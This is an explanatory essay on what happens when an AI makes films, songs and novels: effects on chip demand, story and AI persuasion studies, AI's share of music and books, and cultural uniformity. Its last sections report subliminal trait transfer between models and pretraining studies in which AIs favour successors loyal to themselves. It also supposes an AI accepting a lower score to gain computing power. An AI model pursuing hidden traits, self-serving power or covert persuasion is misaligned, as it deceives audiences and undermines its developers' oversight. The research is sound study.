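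The effect on hardware would probably be unintended, but it could still undermine the ban. A cluster that trains film models can usually train other models too, which is why OpenAI could consider giving Sora's chips to its coding business. The machines would already exist for anyone who broke the ban or waited for a government to lift it. Studios would also give chip makers a lasting market, which the neural network chips of the 1990s lacked.

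Entertainment could probably pay for large clusters. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. NVIDIA's gaming revenue for one year, $16 billion, would cover two such systems. They also project that the leading system of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware if current trends continue, which entertainment alone would struggle to pay for. A ban with an exception for entertainment might therefore slow the growth of the largest clusters considerably while leaving machines as powerful as those of 2025 in use.

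Powerful chips in millions of homes would be harder for a government to monitor than a few film clusters. Gamers have already spread GPUs that widely, and Krizhevsky needed only two to train AlexNet, though today's most capable models need far more. Chip tracking and training caps would have to account for both home machines and clusters.

### Has an AI steered hardware through its works?

None of the cases above shows an AI deliberately using creative work to change computer hardware. People designed the games that sold GPUs, and NVIDIA's managers decided to spend the profits on CUDA. People at OpenAI made Sora and later moved its chips to other work. Sora's users did increase demand for computing, but nothing suggests that the model chose its videos for that purpose.

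Most creative AIs would have little reason to try to increase demand for chips, because chips are an expense for their owners. An AI scored on profit would score higher by making equally popular films with less computing. One scored only on viewing time could favor personalized worlds that need enormous computing clusters, because people spend longer in them. Its developer could weaken that tendency by subtracting the cost of computing from the score. This would not be enough for an AI that wanted more chips for itself, since it might accept a lower score now to get more computing power later.

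## How much do stories change what people believe and do?

A single story usually shifts people's views a little, and mostly on the story's subject. Films, series and radio dramas made by people have had measurable effects on prejudice and health, and soap operas may have led Brazilian women to have fewer children. AI has been more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, but early experiments on AI-written stories have found weaker effects.

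### Why people argue less with a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story *transportation*, and they measure it with questionnaires. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on stories people wrote with an AI's help, participants rated statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally" from 1 to 7. People can also *identify* with a character, which means taking on that character's point of view.

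*Does the Story Matter?* (2025), a study of an educational game about misinformation, reports that theorists expect absorbed viewers who identify with a character to be less likely to resent a message, argue with it or avoid it. Two of them, Slater and Rouner, even claimed that nobody can be absorbed in a story and argue with it at the same time. By this account, someone who would switch off a party's campaign broadcast might happily watch a drama whose hero belongs to that party, and think of fewer objections while watching. Appealing characters who do well in a story may also serve as models of how to behave, according to *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025).

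Experiments partly support the theory. In *Empowering Stories*, people who read about a strong protagonist became more confident that they controlled their own lives, at least for a while. The first of its two experiments found weak evidence that absorption contributed to this effect and no evidence that identification did. The second manipulated both and found that both contributed.

The evidence on correcting false beliefs is less clear. According to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, experiments that found no benefit from presenting a correction as a story used short social media messages, which may be too brief to absorb readers. Many of the experiments in which story corrections worked compared them with no correction, so they can't show that a plain correction would have done worse.

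If absorption does weaken people's objections, it could also affect the inspectors who watch an AI's films before release. They would do better to check a gripping film twice, or to read the script first.

### The average effect of a story

Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with more than 24,000 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of the comparisons, some people received a story and others received nothing or something unrelated. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people in the comparison group differ from each other. *Stories in Action* defines *attitudes* as favorable or unfavorable judgments and *beliefs* as expectations about what is true or likely.

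| What the story changed | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behavior | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| How important an issue seems | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

The average effect across all outcomes was 0.24 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle to about the 59th percentile. That is a respectable result for one film or series, but most people would stay on the same side of the issue.

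The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. It averaged 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the interval for the field experiments includes zero. Where it was unclear which way a story should push people, Rahmani and colleagues also recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction, which tends to raise the averages.

Older reviews found effects in a similar range. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it, and 0.19 for attitudes, both equivalent to a little under 0.4 standard deviations. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations, across 25 studies. In that review, audio and video stories had significant effects on health attitudes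 and behavior, but printed ones did not, which suggests that an AI that makes films might have more influence than one that writes novels. It is unclear whether invented stories work differently from true ones, because Braddock and Dillard's tests of this gave mixed results.

For an AI that writes only to entertain, the most important comparison is between stories designed to teach or persuade and stories made mainly as entertainment. Rahmani and colleagues found almost identical average effects for the two, 0.23 and 0.24. The entertainment included films such as *The Hunger Games*, which researchers tested for its effect on support for radical political action. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers mostly tested the entertainment in laboratories, where effects are larger, and the educational stories in the field. But it gives no reason to think that a story must be designed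 to change people's opinions in order to change them.

Stories may not be much more persuasive than plain messages with the same content. In 14 direct comparisons, stories had an average advantage of 0.23, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. People pay to see films but rarely look for leaflets, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the size and variety of their audience.

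Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited between a week and two years. The two figures come from different studies, so the small gap between them doesn't show that effects fade slowly. Studies that followed the same people over time almost always found that the effect shrank. Few experiments have found that a story changed someone's broad values. Viewers of a drama about HIV, for example, may become kinder to people with HIV without becoming more tolerant in general.

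A story might also change what people think others accept, even if their own beliefs stay the same. Researchers have been interested in this since Elizabeth Levy Paluck measured how a radio soap opera about tolerance affected beliefs and norms in Rwanda. Rahmani and colleagues found only eight studies that measured norms. The average effect was close to zero, but the interval around it is wide enough to include a substantial effect.

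### Soap operas and birth rates

Most experiments test one story or series, while a popular soap opera can reach a country every evening for decades. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studies such a case in Brazil, where the Globo network made nearly all the soap operas. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare how birth rates changed across them.

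Families in these soap operas were unusually small. In the 2008 version of the study, La Ferrara and colleagues examined 115 of the soap operas and found that 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or younger had no children and 21 percent had one. Brazil's total fertility rate in 1970 was 5.8 children per woman.

The Inter-American Development Bank, where two of the researchers worked, reports that the Globo signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points. In the 2008 version, this drop is 6 percent of the average and comparable to the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those over 25, many of whom apparently stopped having children earlier.

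La Ferrara and colleagues had several reasons to credit the soap operas rather than television in general. Parents in areas with Globo's signal were more likely to name their children after current characters. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programs had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to the main female characters. Births in an area started to fall only in the year Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the network expanded into places where families were already shrinking.

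The soap operas still account for only a small part of the fall in Brazil's fertility, about 7 percent by a rough calculation. A drop of 0.6 percentage points in a woman's chance of giving birth in each of her 35 childbearing years adds up to about 0.2 fewer children, while the national average fell by 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991.

It is hard to say whether anyone intended this effect. Several of the writers opposed the military dictatorship and used their plots to spread new ideas, including women's independence. But the government, which had chosen Globo as its partner, was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning. Its support for the network probably helped lower birth rates without anyone in power planning it.

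Watching television also replaces other activities. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, warn that researchers have to account for those lost activities as well as for the programs themselves. In Brazil, the rival network had no effect, which suggests that time spent watching was not the main cause.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

A similar US study shows how easily such evidence can mislead. *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that began in 2009, followed pregnant teenagers. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, Kearney and Levine (2015) compared areas where more and fewer people watched the show and concluded that it reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent. Teenagers at risk of pregnancy might be especially interested in the show, so they used MTV's ratings from before it began to predict where it would be popular. Their 2014 working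 paper also reports that the show increased internet searches and tweets about contraception and abortion.

This method works only if birth rates in areas with many and few MTV viewers would have moved in parallel without the show. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, tested that assumption with data from earlier years and found an "effect" long before the first episode. Something else about the areas must have caused at least part of the difference. *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), an earlier critique, also called the social media evidence fragile. Kearney and Levine have published a reply, but the 4.3 percent figure is at best uncertain.

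Kahn-Lang and Lang use the dispute to argue, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, that researchers who compare two groups of areas should explain why the groups started at different levels and why the reason wouldn't also affect their trends. The Brazilian study has a partial answer, because the government often awarded television licenses as political favors. Anyone who tries to measure the effect of AI-made series will face the same problem, since the areas where people watch them most will differ in other ways too.

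### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence about AI persuasion comes from written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

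The AI did better than every group of human persuaders, even though they included four world debating champions. All the debaters could research the issues in advance, and the best performers won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
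| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to one of the human groups. Debaters who then spent eight hours studying the AI's methods still lost to it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost immediately with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did.

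This explanation makes the result harder to apply to fiction. A film that made 37 factual claims in 14 minutes would be more like a lecture than a story. Human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. An AI that persuades better because it supplies information faster than people can type might have no advantage in a novel. It would keep that advantage when playing an interactive character who talks about politics with a player, because that is also a written conversation.

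In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This shows that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, although the stakes were very low.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

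### Experiments on AI-written stories

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested something much closer to fiction. American parents received personalized letters, supposedly from the future, meant to encourage them to act on climate change. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change behavior. The experiment tried only one set of climate scenarios, so better letters might do more. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an emotional response to a story as evidence that the story will change behavior.

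Readers may also resist a story if they know that an AI wrote it. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read stories about different views on a civic issue. AI-written stories built around personal experience led readers to respect and trust people with other perspectives more than AI-written stories built around opinions did. Several readers were upset when researchers revealed that an AI had written the stories. But readers were bad at guessing whether an AI had written what they read. Between 33 and 48 percent of those given an AI-written story suspected AI, depending on the version, as did 28 percent of those given a text not written by an AI.

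A story may still influence people who are upset about who wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label on an AI film may therefore tell viewers how it was made without reducing its effect on their opinions.

AI can also influence the people who write with it. In *The As-If Machine*, participants wrote stories about themselves while an AI suggested what might happen next, sometimes adding events they had not planned. According to the paper's subtitle, such stories make distant policy risks feel close. This may be a step toward changing someone's opinion of a policy, though it is not the same thing. If a writing assistant changes its users' opinions, it could influence novels published under human names, and readers would have no AI label to warn them.

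### What an AI could add to human storytelling

An AI can write far more stories than people can, but audiences have limited time for them. In the Chinese micro-drama market, for example, most new series find few viewers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. So the number of stories an AI writes matters mainly if they attract a large share of the audience and differ from the stories they replace.

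An AI can tailor stories to individuals more cheaply than a human studio can. The climate letters suggest that tailoring a story can move people emotionally without changing their behavior. Interactive characters are a greater concern, partly because a player may come back to one every day. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping such characters away from current political issues, but banning politics altogether would exclude a good deal of drama.

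An AI could also make many versions of a story and keep the most persuasive. Finding that version is harder than finding the one people watch longest. A studio needs about 15.7/*d*² viewers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would have to survey nearly 6,300 viewers of each version about their opinions, which a large streaming service could do but a small studio couldn't.

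The biggest difference between an AI and human writers may be coordination across works. Human writers disagree, so their stories often push an audience in opposite directions, while one AI could write a thousand series that all push it in the same direction. This could happen without a plan if the model has a consistent bias.

Suppose a woman watches one film a month, and each film moves her opinion on some issue by 0.1 standard deviations, close to the average in field experiments. Suppose also that 83 percent of any shift remains a month later, which roughly matches how the AI's effect on opinions faded in Hackenburg's experiments if it faded steadily. If every film pushes her in the same direction, her opinion eventually moves by 0.1/(1 − 0.83), or about 0.6 standard deviations. If each film pushes in a random direction, her opinion typically ends up 0.1/√(1 − 0.83²), or about 0.18 standard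 deviations, from where it started.

Coordinated films therefore have more than three times the effect of uncoordinated ones, although no single film is more persuasive. The calculation assumes that repeated shifts add up, but real viewers might get bored or notice the message. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

### What still needs measuring

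None of these experiments tested whether full-length films or novels by AI change opinions more or less than similar ones by people. The AI conversations were arguments about policy or appeals for money, and the AI-written stories were short. Because they were in a study, participants also paid more attention than someone half-watching a series over dinner.

A streaming service would be well placed to fill the gap. It could offer AI-made series to a random group of subscribers, let them choose what to watch, and months later survey both that group and subscribers who weren't offered the series about the subjects it dealt with. Comparing everyone in the two groups would capture both the stories' appeal and their influence on viewers. Netflix has already kept a control group to study how its recommendations affect what people watch, but it would also have to ask subscribers what they believe.

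## What happens to a culture when much of its art comes from AI?

AI already makes a large share of new songs and self-published novels, but those works get a far smaller share of people's time and money. If people choose them more often, art could become more uniform, because a few models would make many of the works. Some researchers also worry that culture will stop serving people once they are no longer needed to make it and pass it on. Part of that argument holds even if AI makes the art but people still choose it.

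### How machines take part in culture

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe culture as evolving through three processes, and machines now take part in all of them. *Variation* means that different songs, habits and ideas exist in a population. *Transmission* means that people learn them from one another, and *selection* means that people adopt some more than others.

OpenAI's early image generator DALL·E added to cultural variation when it drew an armchair shaped like an avocado. It had learned about armchairs and avocados from existing images, and only the combination was new. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether such models can produce anything relevant that lies outside human culture.

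The AI country act Breaking Rust is an example of transmission. Its song "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's chart of country digital song sales in November 2025. *Latin and country surge in the US* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the song's phrasing and melodic shape came from the country singer Blanco Brown. Through the AI, his style reached listeners, many of whom had probably never heard of him.

On a streaming service, a recommender selects much of the music. If two people like many of the same songs, it may offer each of them songs that only the other has played. The French streaming service Deezer excludes every song it identifies as fully AI-generated from its recommendations, so listeners have to find those songs some other way.

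A developer who restricts an AI to making songs usually has no control over how music services recommend them. The same AI songs could therefore make one service's music more varied but hardly change another's.

### How much AI art do people consume?

Deezer has the most detailed figures for music because it runs its own detection tool. In early 2025 it received around 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports 75,000 a day in April 2026 and nearly 90,000 in June, when AI tracks first made up more than half of new music on peak days.

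Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Most of the plays came from bots run to collect royalties. If the 85 percent figure still holds, real people's plays of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on Deezer.

Apple Music reports a similar gap. Its vice president Oliver Schusser says that AI music makes up more than a third of the new tracks the service receives but less than 0.5 percent of listening (iPhoneAddict.fr's *Apple Music est submergé par les morceaux IA*). Apple said in a later memo that 65 percent of AI songs had never been played (El Colombiano's *La música con IA no domina*).

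| Works | AI's share of supply | AI's share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | More than half of new tracks on peak days | 1 to 3 percent of streams, mostly by bots in 2025 |
| Music on Apple Music | More than a third of new tracks | Less than 0.5 percent of listening |
| Self-published genre novels on Amazon | About a fifth of titles | About an eighth of revenue |

Even the biggest AI hits are a small share of the whole market. The most popular AI track in Sherman's report, "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", had about 228 million streams worldwide in the first half of 2026. People streamed songs 2.8 trillion times in that period, so the track accounted for less than one stream in 12,000.

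The share on Deezer would presumably be higher if its recommender treated AI tracks like any others, so these numbers don't prove that people dislike AI music. In a survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people couldn't tell two AI songs and one human song apart. Someone who labeled each song at random would get all three right one time in eight, so if that was the test, people did worse than chance.

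Many listeners also have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, and people who switch services may not be typical listeners.

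Spotify has some evidence that listeners reject the worst AI music. After studying which songs users skipped, ignored or complained about, the company removed 50 million tracks of "slop and spam" from its recommendations in 2026, according to Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026). But that category covers spam in general, and Breaking Rust still has around 700,000 monthly listeners on the service.

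In books, the gap between supply and use is much smaller. Tuhin Chakrabarty and his team ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. In about 20 percent of them, the detector attributed at least a quarter of the text to AI (IT之家's *AI挤压作家收入* (2026)). Those novels earned about one in eight sales dollars (Kalau's *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books* (2026)). Detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI, so the true share could be lower.

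A broader study by economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found AI text in about half of the e-books published on Amazon in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2023, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. Their share is higher partly because they also counted books that people wrote with some help from AI.

Chakrabarty's team concludes that AI novels reduce the average income of ordinary human authors in most genres and push their books down the bestseller lists. Reimers and Waldfogel found no evidence that AI had driven established authors out of the market, as Stino explains in *Die stille Flut*. These findings can both be true, because an author can keep publishing while earning less.

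AI already makes most new Chinese micro-dramas, though few of them become hits. People also watch many older works, which slows any change in viewing. Americans streamed about 53 billion hours of older and licensed films and series in the first half of 2026, compared with 13.6 billion hours of the services' own productions. Even if AI made every new series from tomorrow, people would probably still spend most of their viewing hours on human works for some time.

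### Does AI make art more alike?

Language models tend to choose likely words, so they overuse common phrases and neglect rare ones. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' texts were more alike than people's, even with settings that made the models less predictable. It also cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser for the claim that letting AI do the writing makes creative work easier to start but leads everyone to produce similar results.

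Writers who get ideas from the same AI model may not notice that their work is becoming more alike. Suppose a hundred people ask the model for a ghost story idea, and it suggests a lighthouse to forty of them. Each of the forty may find the idea fresh and write a better story because of it, but readers will get forty ghost stories about lighthouses.

Readers may already recognize some habits of AI prose. The publisher Hachette canceled the US release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers pointed to suspected signs of AI, including 159 uses of "sharp" or "sharply" in 247 pages. Ballard says an acquaintance who edited the book used AI. Readers would tire of the same favorite word across thousands of novels, even though it is harmless in one.

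How much such sameness matters depends on how often people choose AI works. In the extreme case, all AI songs would sound identical. If they made up 0.5 percent of listening, two plays picked at random would both be AI songs once in 40,000 times. At an eighth of listening, this would happen once in 64 times, and at half, once in four. The sameness of AI music therefore has almost no effect on what people hear today, but the effect would grow with the square of AI's share.

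That calculation leaves out people who use AI privately. The Decoder reports that a Rolling Stone investigation found top producers and songwriters using AI generators without disclosing it. If the generators steer them all toward similar melodies, music could become more uniform without any increase in AI's official share.

The best evidence that AI can increase variety comes from the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move it estimated a human would make once in 10,000 times. Professional players' decisions had improved very little since 1950, but they improved suddenly after that match. Brinkmann and colleagues report that players copied some of AlphaGo's ideas and also invented moves that differed from both AlphaGo's and earlier players'.

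Art differs from Go in two important ways. AlphaGo discovered much of its strategy by playing against itself, while language models mostly learn to reproduce what people have written. Players can also judge a strange move in Go by whether it helps win the game, but there is no such test for a strange song. Designers can still build systems to produce strange work, though. Brinkmann and colleagues describe an image system designed to avoid established styles, and people rated its pictures as more creative than prestigious contemporary art by humans.

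American listening has not become more uniform as AI uploads have surged, at least by genre and language. R&B and hip-hop made up 41 percent of album consumption in 2023 but 30 percent in the first half of 2026, as country and Latin music grew. English-language music fell to a record low of 87.1 percent of listening. AI probably had little to do with either change, and songs within a genre could still be growing more alike.

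The available evidence on books is about quality. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average new e-book has become worse since AI writing tools spread, but the thousand most successful releases in each category every month have become better, although the top hundred have not. Their explanation is that easier writing allows more attempts, and a few of the extra attempts succeed. They estimate that in 2025, AI-assisted books increased the benefit readers get from the book market by 7 percent.

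Brinkmann and colleagues consider two opposite futures. A few dominant models could make culture more uniform everywhere, or personalized models could give people such different works that they have few in common to discuss. An AI that makes a separate film for each viewer could do some of both if the films share a style but no two people see the same one.

### Better artists, slower progress

Zhong and colleagues modeled what a loss of variety might do over many generations. Each person learns from the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is *z*. The learner's skill is random but usually falls near *z* − α, where α is the typical learning error, and β sets how widely results vary. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a lucky few do better, and the next generation learns from them.

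The model includes two ways of using AI. People who use AI as a *complement* ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, and people who use it as a *substitute* let it produce most of the work. Both uses reduce the learning error (α) and the variation (β). In the main simulation, complement use cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while substitute use cuts both by half.

A short calculation shows why this matters. If *N* people all learn from the same best person in the same way, the highest skill in the group changes each generation by an average of

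β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

The table uses invented values: a group of 1,000 people, with α = 5 and β = 1 before anyone uses AI.

| Way of working | Typical person's distance below the previous best | Rise in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| AI as a complement | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| AI as a substitute | 2.3 | 1.2 |

People who use AI as a substitute for their own work get the best results for themselves, but their group advances half as fast as it would without AI. Progress depends on rare successes, and substitution makes those rarer. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the group that used AI as a substitute led at first, but the group that used AI as a complement overtook it after 18 generations.

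People in the model also tend to copy the habits of anyone more skilled than they are. When everyone mixes freely, using AI as a substitute spreads until everyone does it. Using AI as a complement can survive if people mostly learn within separate groups. The groups that keep more variety then do better over time, and their habits spread to other groups. A music scene or a language community could be such a group if its members mostly learn from each other.

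The model assumes that AI reduces variation, so its results aren't evidence that AI does so. It also keeps AI's abilities fixed for generations, although real AI systems improve every few months. It measures everyone on a single scale of skill, which suits boat building better than art, since punk, for example, was not a more skillful version of earlier rock music.

Even so, the model suggests that a developer who restricts an AI to creative work may have to choose between protecting variety and limiting the AI's influence on individuals. An AI that hands over finished films is easy to inspect, but people are likely to use it as a substitute for human film-makers. An AI that discusses drafts with film-makers would be closer to a complement, but it would work through written conversation, where AI has been most persuasive.

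### When culture no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Their argument about culture starts with how ideas and customs spread. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through force.

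Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. A custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. This gave culture some protection against the worst outcomes, though Kulveit and colleagues call it far from perfect. Printing presses and cameras didn't remove that protection, because people still had to create the works and respond to them. AI could eventually replace people in both roles, and then a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people around it.

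Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, *relative disempowerment*, human art flourishes but matters less. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal in their countries. In the more extreme one, *absolute disempowerment*, culture either changes too fast for people to understand or actively works against them, and it may end up existing mainly for AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the milder result isn't obviously bad in itself, but they expect people to be much less able to steer their culture.

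### If AI makes the art and people still choose it

If an AI were restricted to making songs, films and novels for people, culture would still depend partly on people, because the AI's works would need an audience. The AI songs on Apple Music that nobody has played have no influence on listeners. A song that drove its fans away would lose its place in the culture, much as it would today.

Art would no longer need human makers. A producer who wants to make a film that celebrates a massacre now has to find writers, actors and a crew, and some of them will refuse. With a capable AI, the producer would not need anyone's agreement. The AI's developer could train it to refuse such work, but then one company would make a decision that thousands of artists now make separately.

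Automation can also bypass or weaken human choice. According to The Decoder, a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, which earned him more than $8 million in royalties. This was fraud, which streaming services try to stop, but it shows that art can make money without a human audience. Recommendation systems weaken human choice less obviously, because listeners mostly choose from what these systems offer them.

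The guardrail has also always been slow and crude. It works against customs that ruin whole communities, so it would not stop a series that makes each viewer lose an hour of sleep. Even a cultural change that did ruin a community might take decades to do so, while an AI could produce thousands of new works in a day.

The argument about speed applies most directly to a restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect faster cultural change to be dangerous even if AI systems try only to make works that people enjoy. The systems could test far more works than human artists and find people's psychological weaknesses sooner. People would also have less time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the suspicion most people now have of spam email.

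The music industry's response to AI gives some reason to hope that a culture can develop defenses against harmful AI art. Deezer began detecting AI tracks at the start of 2025, labeled them from that June, and promised listeners a switch to hide them by the end of 2026. Tidal no longer pays royalties for fully AI-generated tracks, and Bandcamp has banned them. But these companies were responding to fraud and to songs that listeners didn't want. A series that people love and that slowly harms them would produce fewer complaints. Spotify also expects AI tracks to become harder to detect as generators improve.

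One could object that people who freely choose AI works are probably better off, as Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate for books suggests. This objection is strong against the view that AI art is worthless, but weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the estimate relies on readers' present tastes, which AI works may have changed.

The guardrail also needs rival communities with different cultures, just as the complement users in Zhong and colleagues' model need separate groups. If one AI supplied films to every country, a harmful change in its style could reach all of them at once, leaving no unaffected community for comparison. Licensing a single, carefully inspected creative AI would therefore weaken this protection. Several independent systems trained on different traditions would preserve more of it, but each would need its own inspection.

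## Can an AI's creative works shape the AI systems that come after it?

An AI's creative works can shape later AI systems if developers train those systems on them. Researchers have changed one AI's behavior by training it on short stories written by another. But they used small sets of specially written text, and the effect of ordinary songs and novels mixed into the rest of a new model's training data is much less clear.

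Developers train new models on text, pictures and recordings from the internet, and a restricted AI's works will be among them. The next model may write software or manage a company's accounts, even if the older AI only wrote songs and stories. It might pick up a preference that those works never mention, imitate their characters, or turn out worse because it learned from imitations of human work.

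### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that refers to owls. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers. The student names owls more often than before when asked about its favorite animal. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 examples in their version.

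The effect depends mainly on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. According to Blank and colleagues, the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. As the student learns to imitate those numbers, its activity shifts in a similar direction, which also makes owls more likely in that network. Other models represent owls differently, so the same numbers don't have this effect on them.

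The trait can also show up in pictures. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on 100,000 number lists, then used them as the part of an image generator that reads the user's request. When the student's teacher favored owls, requests for "A creature of the night" produced owls 7.9 percentage points more often. Students whose teachers favored a color or an art style barely changed the pictures.

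A teacher's attitude toward a topic carried over to its students less reliably than the topic itself. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 percent of its answers. Students did so in 42 percent of answers when their teacher loved cats and in 39 percent when it hated them. Attitude mattered much more for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65 percent of answers when their teacher loved it and in 3 percent when it hated it.

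Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when tested with none. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its fine-tuning service uses LoRA.

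Subliminal learning therefore poses little risk to a rival company that trains a new model on an AI's songs, because its model doesn't start as a copy of the songwriting AI and pretraining changes all the weights. The risk is greater inside one company, which might fine-tune a copy of the songwriting AI's base model on the songs to make a chatbot with a livelier style. The AI could pass on its traits without trying to, just as the teacher did while only continuing lists. But the experiments trained students on numbers, code and paraphrased text, so it is uncertain whether songs, novels or pictures would have the same effect.

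### Learning how to behave from stories

A story can also influence a model through what it openly depicts. If most of the AIs depicted in a model's training data lie to their makers, the model may learn to expect this of AIs and lie too. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying the material about AI in their training data.

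They then gave the models thousands of invented dilemmas. In one, an AI could make its successor loyal either to the developers or to its own values. Across the dilemmas, a model trained on ordinary data chose the *misaligned* option, which went against its developers' wishes, 45 percent of the time. When extra documents about badly behaved AIs made up about 1 percent of the data, the rate rose to 51 percent. The same amount of text about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent. On a separate set of questions that had no matching documents, the documents about bad behavior made no difference, but those about good behavior lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

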